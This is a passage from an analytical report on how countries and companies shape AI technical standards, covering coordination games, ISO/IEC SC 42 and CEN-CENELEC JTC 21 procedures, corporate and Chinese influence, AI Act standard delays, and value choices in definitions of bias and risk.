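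They both adopt A with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both adopt B with the same probability, so they coordinate only 4/9 of the time. In another 4/9 of cases each insists on its own standard, and in the remaining 1/9 each adopts the other's, so they still fail to match. Each country expects 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33, which is less than the 3 it would get by accepting the rival's standard. A negotiator who rejects a standard because it favours a rival may therefore leave their own country worse off, even if the standard does favour the rival.

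The calculation is a reasonable picture of a dispute in which neither side knows how stubborn the other is, although governments don't choose standards at random. Japan, Europe and the United States failed to coordinate on high-definition television. Each backed its own system, which led to three incompatible regional standards, as Hart recounts in *Technology Standards* (2008). Europe had also backed its own approach to computer networks, but it adapted quickly once the internet's protocols had won.

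### Switching costs and lock-in

Countries rarely choose a standard from scratch. Suppose Belmont already uses B, and moving to A would cost it c for new documents, retraining and tests. If Arden sticks to A, Belmont gets 3 − c by switching and 1 by keeping B. It therefore switches if c is below 2 and keeps B if c is above 2.

A common standard raises the two countries' combined payoff from 2 to 8, so the switch benefits them jointly at any cost below 6. But Belmont would bear the whole cost and get only a third of the gain, so at costs between 2 and 6 it does better not to switch, and the joint gain is lost.

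A high switching cost can also help Belmont. If c is 3, Belmont does best to stay on B whatever Arden does. If Arden's own switching cost is low, it then does best to adopt B and accept 3. If both countries face costs above 2, neither switches and each gets 1. Electrical plugs are in roughly this position, according to *Standards for Global Markets*. A common plug would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, new outlets in every home in many countries.

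Some countries do switch to a shared standard despite the work involved. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) describes how India adopted metric units between 1956 and 1962. Indian Railways alone had to revise more than 35,000 standard drawings, and a shortage of draftsmen slowed the work. The gains were also large, because a 1950 survey had found 143 different systems of weight in rural areas.

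A party that has switched standards can be locked in, because it would lose something by switching back. Suppose Belmont now uses A, and returning to B would reduce its payoff by 3. If it left alone, it would get 1 − 3 = −2 instead of its present 3. A's sponsor could therefore raise fees or block revisions, and Belmont would stay as long as it lost less than 5. Patent holders can exploit lock-in by charging high royalties on technology that a standard requires. Some standards bodies make their members license such patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but Hart notes that others do not.

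A country with a large market can also make others worse off for refusing its standard. If Arden bars products that do not follow A, Belmont's payoff from holding out might fall from 1 to −1. Belmont would then switch to A at any switching cost below 4, where before the limit was 2. At a cost of 3, it would switch and end up with 0, less than the 1 it had before the ban. When refusing a standard means losing access to a market, wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that the standard benefits its adopters.

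### When one party pays for everything

None of the five countries in the earlier example built the test suite, because none valued it above its cost of 10 million. In what Olson calls a privileged group, one member values the good enough to pay for it alone. The others get it for free, but the member that pays chooses the design. Suppose one of the five countries is willing to sponsor the suite and can choose between two designs, each costing 10 million.

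| Millions | Sponsor's own design | Broader design |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the sponsor | 14 | 12 |
| Benefit to each of the other four | 2 | 5 |
| Total benefit minus cost | 12 | 22 |

The sponsor clears 4 million from its own design and 2 million from the broader one, so it builds its own. The four other users are glad to have it, but the broader design would be worth 12 million more to them in total and would cost the sponsor only 2 million. If each of the four contributed 1 million towards the broader design, the sponsor would clear 6 million and each of them 4 million. But each would rather let the other three contribute. The sponsor solved the free-rider problem of funding the suite by paying for it, but the same problem returns when the other users try to change the design.

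Sponsors can fairly reply that the other users paid nothing. If the sponsor in this example valued its own design at only 11 million, its net gain would be 1 million, half that of each other user. Choosing the design is an advantage, but anyone measuring that advantage should subtract what the sponsor spent.

Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to AI. Great powers might contribute to safety by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead, and other countries could still benefit. They add that powers acting separately may provoke each other into racing, which would reduce that benefit.

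The economic historian Charles Kindleberger similarly argued that the world economy needed a single dominant state to stabilise it, because smaller countries would all be tempted to leave the task to others. Krasner and Robert Gilpin accepted this reasoning but gave more weight to security, according to *Hegemonic stability theory*, an assessment of the idea. In their view, a dominant state can promote open trade without endangering itself. A state with a close rival in AI is less secure, so it may withhold a tool that it would share on Olson's reasoning alone.

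Kindleberger also wrote about standards directly in his 1983 article *Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods*, reprinted in the collection *The Economics of Standards*. Hart cites it for the view that standards are collective goods because they reduce transaction costs for everyone. For instance, a buyer who trusts the seller's scales doesn't have to weigh the goods again. Compatibility standards can also become more useful to existing users with each new user.

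The same standard can also bring private benefits. Members of an industry consortium often pool their patents and license them to one another on better terms than outsiders get. The whole group benefits from cheaper access, but only the patent owners collect royalties. Bunduchi, Williams and Graham (2004), in *Between public and private*, argue that the rise of such consortia replaced the technocratic idealism of the formal standards bodies with commercial interests. That probably overstates the idealism of the formal bodies, where firms from some countries have had more success than firms from others.

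### Why some parties win more often

In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied ISO and IEC and found that rule-making by technical experts is highly political. They argue that a country's influence depends on whether its standards bodies give firms timely information and present a united position, rather than on its economic power.

Early involvement and a united national position matter because of how ISO and IEC develop standards. A draft passes through five stages and becomes more specific at each one. Members cannot reopen a point settled at an earlier stage unless they reject the whole draft, so firms that arrive late can change only details. Consensus means that no member sustains a technical objection, and a country whose experts contradict each other will struggle to present an objection as the national position.

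Most European countries have one national standards body, structured much like ISO, and these bodies can agree on a position through CEN and CENELEC before international work begins. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which earn money by selling their own standards and share news of international projects only with their members. Büthe and Mattli's theory is that European institutions fit ISO and IEC better and so give European firms an advantage, even though the fit may be an accident of history.

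*Standards for Global Markets* reports a survey that Büthe and Mattli ran in 2001 and 2002 to test the theory. They received 1,385 responses from firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, across five industries, including chemicals and medical devices.

| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
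| Know of a planned standard by the last stage at which they can influence it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to act for them | 3.1% | 16.0% |

American firms also reported more often than European firms that initial proposals differed from their current practice. The gap was modest (an average of 2.42 against 2.06 on a five-point scale), but it suggests that European firms had an advantage before the committees began to negotiate. Both groups rarely asked their governments to intervene.

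These results count against two simpler explanations. If standards committees were only looking for the best engineering solution, neither side should have been consistently less satisfied. If economic power decided the outcome, American and European firms should have done about equally well, because their economies were evenly matched.

The survey compares two equally powerful economies, so it is weak evidence about contests between unequal ones. Büthe and Mattli themselves expected firms from rich countries to dominate, since travel and expert time cost money. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, concludes that political, economic and strategic factors all drive its work. The evidence supports Büthe and Mattli's claim that domestic organisation matters a good deal, but gives much weaker support to their further claim that economic power does not determine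 influence.

### How far this fits AI

Most AI safety standards are meant to limit harm, and AI systems can work together without them. Two developers can test for the same danger by different methods and both sell working products. In the game, this raises the payoff from having separate standards. If that payoff is 2.5 instead of 1, Belmont gains only 0.5 by joining A and will stay on B if switching costs more than that. If it has already adopted A, it also loses less by leaving. Lock-in is therefore weaker, but a common standard is harder to achieve.

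Krasner's contrast between distributional conflict and market failure is also less sharp here. Developers may agree on the right tests and still skip them to save money, as in the prisoners' dilemma that Abbott and Snidal distinguish from coordination. Choosing between two standards would not solve that problem. But trying to solve it can create a distributional conflict, because the parties have to decide which harms to restrict and how strictly, and each choice burdens some developers more than others.

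Certification is closer to Krasner's cases. *Standards for Global Markets* explains that carmakers have to run at least two sets of safety tests because American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies. An AI developer that needs separate certificates for two markets would likewise pay for two audits. With a common certificate it would need only one, but the country whose scheme was adopted would already have trained auditors and companies whose records fit the requirements. Protocols that let AI agents use other companies' software also resemble Krasner's cases, because an agent that uses the wrong protocol may not work at all.

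Benchmarks fall somewhere in between. A developer can run several without making its model incompatible with anything, but scores on a new benchmark cannot be compared directly with years of results on an old one. This helps an established benchmark stay in use even if its critics have a better design.

Much of this lock-in is still a prediction. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported low adoption, so most AI standards have had little chance to lock users in. Legal recognition, such as the EU gives to harmonised standards, could change that quickly by making it harder not to use a standard.

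Büthe and Mattli's theory implies that European firms should do well in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. The absence of OpenAI and other leading developers from formal standards work should add to that advantage. However, the theory assumes that technical expertise is broadly similar across advanced economies. In AI, a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, have much of the knowledge needed to write a detailed standard for advanced models. They can also write their own specifications outside SC 42. A well-organised delegation may therefore get the standard it wants from SC 42 but find that the leading developers ignore it.

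### What can soften the advantage

The game above happens once, but countries negotiate many standards over many years. If Arden and Belmont take turns, each gets 5 + 3 = 8 over two rounds, an average of 4, which is well above the 2.33 each can expect from the standoff. Arden also has a reason to give way when its turn comes, because insisting on A while Belmont uses B would get it 1 instead of 3. The arrangement is weaker if Arden can always commit first. Countries also can't easily switch the same standard back and forth, because they would face the switching costs each time. They can instead trade across subjects, for example by adopting Arden's approach to audits and Belmont's approach to incident reports. Such a trade is fair only if the two subjects matter about equally.

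Side payments can even out the gains from a single decision. If both adopt A and Arden pays Belmont 1, each ends up with 4. Payments can also overcome switching costs. If switching costs Belmont 3, it would end up with nothing after moving to A, but Arden gains 4 from a common standard and could give Belmont 2 of that. Arden would then have 3 and Belmont 2, more than the 1 each gets if they use different standards. Arden might pay with free patent licences or help with retraining. But Belmont has an incentive to exaggerate its costs, and Arden may find them hard to check.

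A sponsor's advantage can also fade with time. France's revolutionary government promised the metric system "for all people, for all time", but the system initially spread across Europe largely through Napoleon's conquests, as the World Bank recounts. France now seems to get little advantage from it, and no French company collects royalties on the metre. When India replaced its mixture of local and British units, supporters of the metric system could present it as less tied to colonial rule. The system's French origin mattered less over time because any country could make its own rulers and scales.

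A biased standard may be revised too late to undo the harm to a competitor. In 1986 a Japanese product-safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. The committee had excluded foreign manufacturers from its meetings. American and European governments challenged the standard under international trade rules, and the Japanese side withdrew it during the preliminary consultations. By then, according to *Standards for Global Markets*, that winter's selling season was effectively over. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a developer could lose most of a model's sales before a committee corrected a biased standard.

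## How companies and governments shape formal technical standards

The Japanese ski committee favoured local manufacturers by keeping foreign ones out of its meetings. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, is open to any country whose national standards body joins. A company or government that wants an advantage there usually has to gain it within the rules, mostly by doing more of the committee's work than others do.

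### From proposal to publication in SC 42

A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national standards body. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' joint rulebook, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five must also nominate experts to work on it. A company can't normally propose a standard itself, but it can join a national body and persuade that body to do so. The proposal sets the title and scope, so a subject is easiest to include or exclude at this stage.

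A working group of experts then writes the draft. A convenor runs the group and judges when it has reached consensus, and an editor maintains the text. Taking part at this stage mainly requires working time and travel, plus any fee for belonging to the national body. Companies often already have an internal policy on the subject, which they can offer as a starting text. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) note in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that people who produce early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard.

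The committee next sends the draft to the national bodies for written comments, which the working group has to resolve. Reading a long technical draft closely enough to propose new wording takes days, so a country with one part-time volunteer can comment on only a few clauses, while a large delegation can cover all of them.

National bodies then vote on the whole text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons aren't counted. If all 45 of SC 42's participating members vote and no one else does, it takes 12 negative votes to block a draft. If 15 of them abstain, it takes only 8. Each abstention therefore gives more weight to the votes of the other countries, including any whose position a company helped to write.

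If the vote requires no technical changes, ISO and IEC can publish the standard at once. Otherwise, the national bodies vote yes or no in a final ballot. A shorter route lets an outside organisation write its own specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this route involves less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to capture the resulting standard.

### Who can keep up with the work

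Roberts and Ziosi's 50 interviews, which focused on fairness standards for language models, are useful evidence on who takes these opportunities. The researchers deliberately chose a varied group, including people who write standards in the formal bodies, people in competing organisations such as industry consortia, and officials and companies that use standards. This sample can show how influence works, but not how often each method succeeds.

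Interviewees saw some good in SC 42's broad membership, and one called AI the most diverse standards work they had taken part in. But countries in the Global North sent far larger delegations and were more active in discussions. Members from the Global South often abstained because they were less involved. Interviewees also thought civil society and small firms were underrepresented.

The main obstacle is time. One interviewee contrasted experts whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Eighty hours may be an exaggeration, but even a 40-hour week would be eight times the civil society figure. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. The shortest ISO projects take 18 months, so a newcomer who joins one at the start may not be ready to contribute fully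 until it is finished.

Several interviewees said that large companies place experts in more than one national committee. The rule of one vote per country is neutral between countries, but a company with offices in ten countries can try to influence ten votes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found the same practice in Europe. An anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give very similar opinions in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. A company's expert can still lose the argument inside a national committee, but the practice makes agreement between countries weaker evidence that a text suits them all.

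Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and other leading developers are absent from SC 42 partly because they have no tradition of standards work. The most influential companies in the committee are therefore often established technology firms, which may know its procedures better than the most advanced models.

### The European route

After the European Commission requests standards for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them in five working groups. People and organisations in member countries can then comment in a public enquiry, even if they do not belong to a national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies then vote. The Commission reviews the published text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

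Public authorities have more control in JTC 21 than in SC 42. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. A year earlier, a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but does not write the text. EU law also gives a place to organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. These organisations can argue in the working groups but have no vote.

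The national bodies that do vote rely on their own committees, and few publish who sits on them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that, where membership was published, industry held more than half the places in France and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. In Britain, which still takes part in European standards work despite Brexit, only 2 of the 89 committee members came from civil society. An officer of one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but can argue for it with more or less conviction.

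Work in SC 42 also influences European standards. The European bodies have agreed to prioritize ISO and IEC standards that meet European needs, and most of the 11 AI documents they had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC, according to ETUC. A company that shapes a text in SC 42 may therefore not need to win the same argument again in JTC 21.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, was an exception. Companies that sell in many countries had good reason to want it used for the AI Act too, because they could then run one management system everywhere. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said the US and Big Tech pushed hard for it. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard in SC 42 and the European project. But the Commission found the standard unsuitable because ISO and IEC treat risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to people's health, safety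 and fundamental rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

The Commission thinks that industry should have a central role in JTC 21, because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public. JTC 21 has a website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and a task group on inclusiveness, but it does not publish a list of its experts and their employers.

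Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the categories the group reported.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
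| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Four worked for Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample.

The group admits that the list is incomplete but sees no reason to suspect bias in who reports membership online. That is too confident, because a consultant who hopes to attract clients has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. The sample may also miss more than half of the committee, which has over 300 experts according to ITU, though the Commission says more than 200. If there are 300, the true business share could be anywhere from 26% (if none of the missing experts came from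 business) to 78% (if all of them did).

JTC 21's task group sent out its own questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. That seems to contradict both the campaigners and the Commission's own statement two months earlier that industry was still in the majority. The counts may differ partly because of how consultants were classified. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants in its sample as independents, corporations would have made up only 38% of that sample. Outsiders can't check this explanation because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform.

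Consultants are also difficult to classify because they need not publicly declare whose interests they represent. Some may speak for technology companies. But firms such as Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which both have several people on the committee, can also earn money by helping companies comply, so they may gain from detailed requirements that their clients would rather avoid.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 and asked for the standards committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which include disclosure of members and their interests. The Commission replied that the rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but not a reason to keep their employers secret. Even the Commission can see only which national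 body appointed each expert. Releasing drafts might reduce CEN and CENELEC's sales, but a list of employers has no obvious commercial value.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified much of its own role but that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

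### The delays and the first AI Act standard

The Commission's first standards request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the European standards bodies asked JTC 21 to have a small group of active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measures exceptional. A small group can write faster, but it is unlikely to include people who have only five hours a week for the work.

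JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, after the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it are now presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act.

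Other standards are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* listed January 2027 as the expected publication date.

Companies were originally due to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, three weeks after CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard. The EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

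Delay in a committee can delay the law. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling on purpose. They offered no direct proof, and there are more ordinary explanations. The committee had to turn legal language about fundamental rights into technical requirements, which European harmonised standards had not done before, and the original deadline was short. The delay also hurt small firms that were waiting to learn what the law required of them.

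### Chinese influence and the American response

China's government openly treats standards as industrial policy. It has been reforming its standards system since 2014, and a national outline from 2021 described standards as a tool for upgrading industry. The outline also set a target of 85% alignment between Chinese and international standards, which Sheehan and Feldgoise consider unrealistic for the foreseeable future. China could move towards that target by adopting other countries' rules or by getting its own accepted abroad. In 2024, four government departments issued guidelines that called for Chinese participation in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026.

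The best-known complaint about Chinese conduct in AI standards dates from December 2019, when the Financial Times reported from leaked documents that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles. The proposals broke no rule, and Western companies do the same elsewhere. The worry was about where the standards would be used. Experts told the newspaper that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. A company whose cameras already met the standard would have a head start in selling to those governments.

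Sheehan and Feldgoise disagree with the American politicians and commentators who often took such episodes as signs that China was taking over international standards. In 2021 China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees, up from 465 in 2005, but Britain and Germany took part in more. China ranked sixth in committee secretariats, with 69, slightly fewer than it held in 2016. Of 15 submissions to NIST from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, one described undue Chinese influence and two more mentioned that the concern existed.

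These submissions are fairly weak evidence, as Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge, because companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or overreaction in Washington. Some manipulation has occurred. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms standards meetings had been ordered to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such orders breach the norms of standards bodies, but the American standards professionals whom Sheehan and Feldgoise consulted regarded these cases as exceptions.

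Sheehan and Feldgoise also think the ITU is a poor guide to how other standards bodies work. Its members are governments, and participants complain that its weaker procedures let geopolitics drive decisions. Chinese companies reportedly submit dozens of poor proposals there, often because their government pays a subsidy for each one. Many firms have responded by leaving the ITU or ignoring its standards. China can still benefit at home, because if it gets a Chinese standard through the ITU, it can require foreign companies to follow it and defend the rule under trade law as based on an international standard.

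Their main reassurance, that industry can ignore a bad voluntary standard, is weaker for AI than for most technologies. A government that buys surveillance equipment can insist on a standard whatever industry thinks, and European law gives some AI standards legal effect.

More recent evidence about AI committees fits a strong Chinese presence much better than Chinese dominance. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that Huawei employees were among the convenors of its working groups, both influential positions. But employees of Nvidia and the Japanese company Fujitsu were also convenors, and the American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. In JTC 21, the four Huawei employees were 7% of the corporate members in the sample. However, no public study has traced which country's proposals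 end up in AI standards.

American policy since 2025 has been just as open about seeking national advantage. When the Commerce Department announced CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to work with NIST to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The next month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told officials to use standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

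The American government has a reasonable case for taking part more actively, as Sheehan and Feldgoise had recommended. They also warned that cutting public funding or banning Chinese participants could damage the system more than China had. But a third country has little reason to treat "dominance" as more neutral when Washington uses the word than when critics apply it to Beijing. It would do better to compare the two governments' proposals.

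### What companies stand to gain

Compliance costs are probably the largest commercial stake in AI standards, because much of the cost is the same for small and large firms. If meeting a standard costs 300,000 euros a year, a company with 3 million euros in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while a company with 3 billion spends 0.01%. A strict standard can therefore protect a large company from small competitors, even if the large company would have preferred a less strict standard.

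In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) expect the AI Act's standards to act as barriers to market entry, particularly for start-ups, and say that companies need at least 12 months to implement them. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as forecast, companies with high-risk systems in areas such as employment will have less than 11 months to apply it. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI, so he has ties both to firms that bear the costs of the standards and to a business that could profit from them.

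Auditors and testing companies earn money from certification, but the AI Act limits this income because providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. Voluntary certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, are a separate market.

Patents matter much less for most AI standards than they do in telecoms. A phone can't connect to a 5G network without using patented methods, so a company such as Huawei could earn royalties from a mobile network standard. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 mainly require organisations to assess risks, keep records and assign responsibilities. Organisations can generally do this without using patented inventions, which makes royalties hard to earn. Patents could matter more where AI standards specify how systems exchange or compress data, including in some of the ITU's work on networks.

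### Widening participation

The EU already pays for some groups to take part in setting standards. According to the European Commission, the EU gives an average of €1.65 million a year to the organisation that represents small firms, €1.37 million to the consumer organisation, €833,000 to the environmental one and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. The total of about €4.2 million covers all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part.

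This money has had visible results. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The environmental organisation seems mostly to monitor the AI work. The grants help less at the international level, because the four organisations have no automatic place in ISO and IEC committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part there would require twice the resources. Since many European texts start in SC 42, organisations funded only for JTC 21 may get involved after others have made the important choices.

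Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, continued grants for academics and for people from the Global South, who currently have few sources of such funding. Standards bodies already offer training, but interviewees rarely mentioned it as useful.

Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. Many newcomers could not attend consistently, so new people kept joining and reopening questions on which the group had nearly agreed. Others did not fully understand the procedures. The delay is a serious problem in a field where standards already take too long, but it is partly a result of poor funding. A grant that pays one person to stay for a whole project should cause less disruption than the same money divided among several people who each attend a few meetings.

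NIST is trying to make the process broader and faster with "zero drafts." Before formal work begins, it gathers views from a wide range of people and uses them to prepare a preliminary draft that a standards body can take as its starting point. People can contribute without spending years on a committee. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, similarly collects comments from outsiders and passes them on. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them meaningful influence. They have a point, because a committee can change or drop anything in a draft when the people who commented on it are no longer involved.

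Zero drafts also give their sponsor an advantage. If early drafts shape the final standard, NIST gains influence by preparing them. NIST belongs to the same department that wants American dominance of AI standards. Other countries could reduce this advantage by preparing their own drafts, or by asking NIST to publish the comments it receives and explain which ones it rejected.

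## How definitions and thresholds carry values

Members of standards committees have to argue on technical grounds, even when they disagree about values. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards work grew out of purely technical questions, such as how to measure whether a device is safe, and has little tradition of dealing with social ones. But a committee can settle a moral question by defining a term or setting a threshold, without ever debating the moral question itself.

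### What counts as bias

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report by SC 42 (TR 24027), describes methods for finding and reducing bias. It contains guidance rather than requirements, but has spread widely. The European standards bodies adopted it jointly (CEN/CLC, 2023), and Singapore has its own edition (Singapore Standards, 2026).

On Roberts and Ziosi's reading, TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and does not directly address fairness. That would be a significant moral choice. A system trained on a sexist manager's past decisions might predict perfectly whom he would promote. It would make no errors about men or women, so it would count as unbiased by the test of accuracy, even though it would reproduce his sexism.

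In their report, ISO and IEC define bias broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Bias in this sense can be useful, since a system that sorts loan applications has to treat some of them differently. ISO and IEC also warn that measures of statistical error are not enough to detect discrimination. Accuracy still matters in parts of their report, such as the advice to check a model's performance separately for each demographic group.

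In their report, ISO and IEC decline to define fairness because ideas of it vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. That is reasonable, but the report still contains value judgements. It describes fair treatment as free of unjust discrimination and respectful of "established facts, beliefs and norms", which favours existing norms. Its example of bias with a positive effect is a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for its past underrepresentation, which many people would call unfair.

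The report offers several measures of fairness without choosing between them. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 30. It would satisfy *equalized odds*, which requires equal error rates across groups, because it would make no errors. But it would fail *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates, by 30 percentage points. To approve 45 from each group, the bank would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who would not.

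The tester also chooses the largest acceptable gap between groups, which ISO/IEC TR 24027 calls the "delta". It advises testers to choose the measure and the delta beforehand and to be open about their priorities. This is good practice, but it leaves the moral choice to the company. Two companies could follow TR 24027 faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same system, so a claim to have followed it means little unless the company also states its measure and delta.

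### The four-fifths rule in two countries

The US four-fifths rule fixes both choices, since it compares selection rates and sets the lowest acceptable ratio at 80%.

Suppose an employer accepts 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women. The women's acceptance rate is 82% of the men's, so the employer passes the 80% rule, although chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 times. A smaller employer accepts 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. Its ratio is 60%, so it fails, although luck could easily explain the difference. The American guidelines of 1978 that contain the rule allow for both situations and treat 80% as a rule of thumb, so a standard that copied only the number would be cruder.

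The interviewee who told Roberts and Ziosi that such a standard would be illegal to deploy in the UK was only partly right. Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets no ratio. A requirement that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. An employer with a ratio of 82% could therefore lose a case, and one with a ratio of 70% could win if it justified the requirement.

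Calculating the ratio breaks no British law, but an employer could not safely rely on a pass as a defence. Relaxing the selection criteria for one group until the ratio reached 80% would probably count as direct discrimination. A standard that required such an adjustment would be unlawful to follow in Britain. Otherwise, the main problem for a British firm would be that the standard gave it less legal protection than the wording suggested.

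The rule has also lost some of its standing in the United States, where it originated. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on unintended discrimination, which the ratio helps to detect. If an international committee had built the rule into a standard, it would now be promoting a test that the United States has partly abandoned.

### Risk to whom

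ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. The objectives are those of the organisation that uses the standard. The EU's AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, identified this contrast between the Act and the ISO risk standards in a 2024 assessment led by Josep Soler Garrido. The same contrast counted against ISO/IEC 42001 when the Commission considered that standard for the Act.

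Whether a company judges a safeguard by its effect on its own finances or on the people it protects can affect what the company does. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool on 50,000 patients a year, and the tool seriously harms five of them. One of the five wins 200,000 euros in compensation. A safeguard that would prevent all five injuries costs 500,000 euros a year. It would leave the group 300,000 euros a year worse off, but it would prevent each serious injury for 100,000 euros, which many people would think well worth paying.

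Under ISO's definition, the group could make patient safety one of its objectives, alongside money, and ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to assess how their systems affect people. An open definition also suits a voluntary standard that has to work for banks, charities and ministries. But the organisation chooses its own objectives, and patients who disagree have no say under the standard.

The EU's approach involves value judgements too. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not protect people those systems harm. It also leaves room for disagreement about which systems are high-risk. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study of more than 100 systems that the appliedAI Institute did before the Act was final. The institute classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other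 40%. Depending on how regulators resolve the unclear cases, the high-risk rules could cover anything from 18% to 58% of the sample.

### What three governments count as a risk

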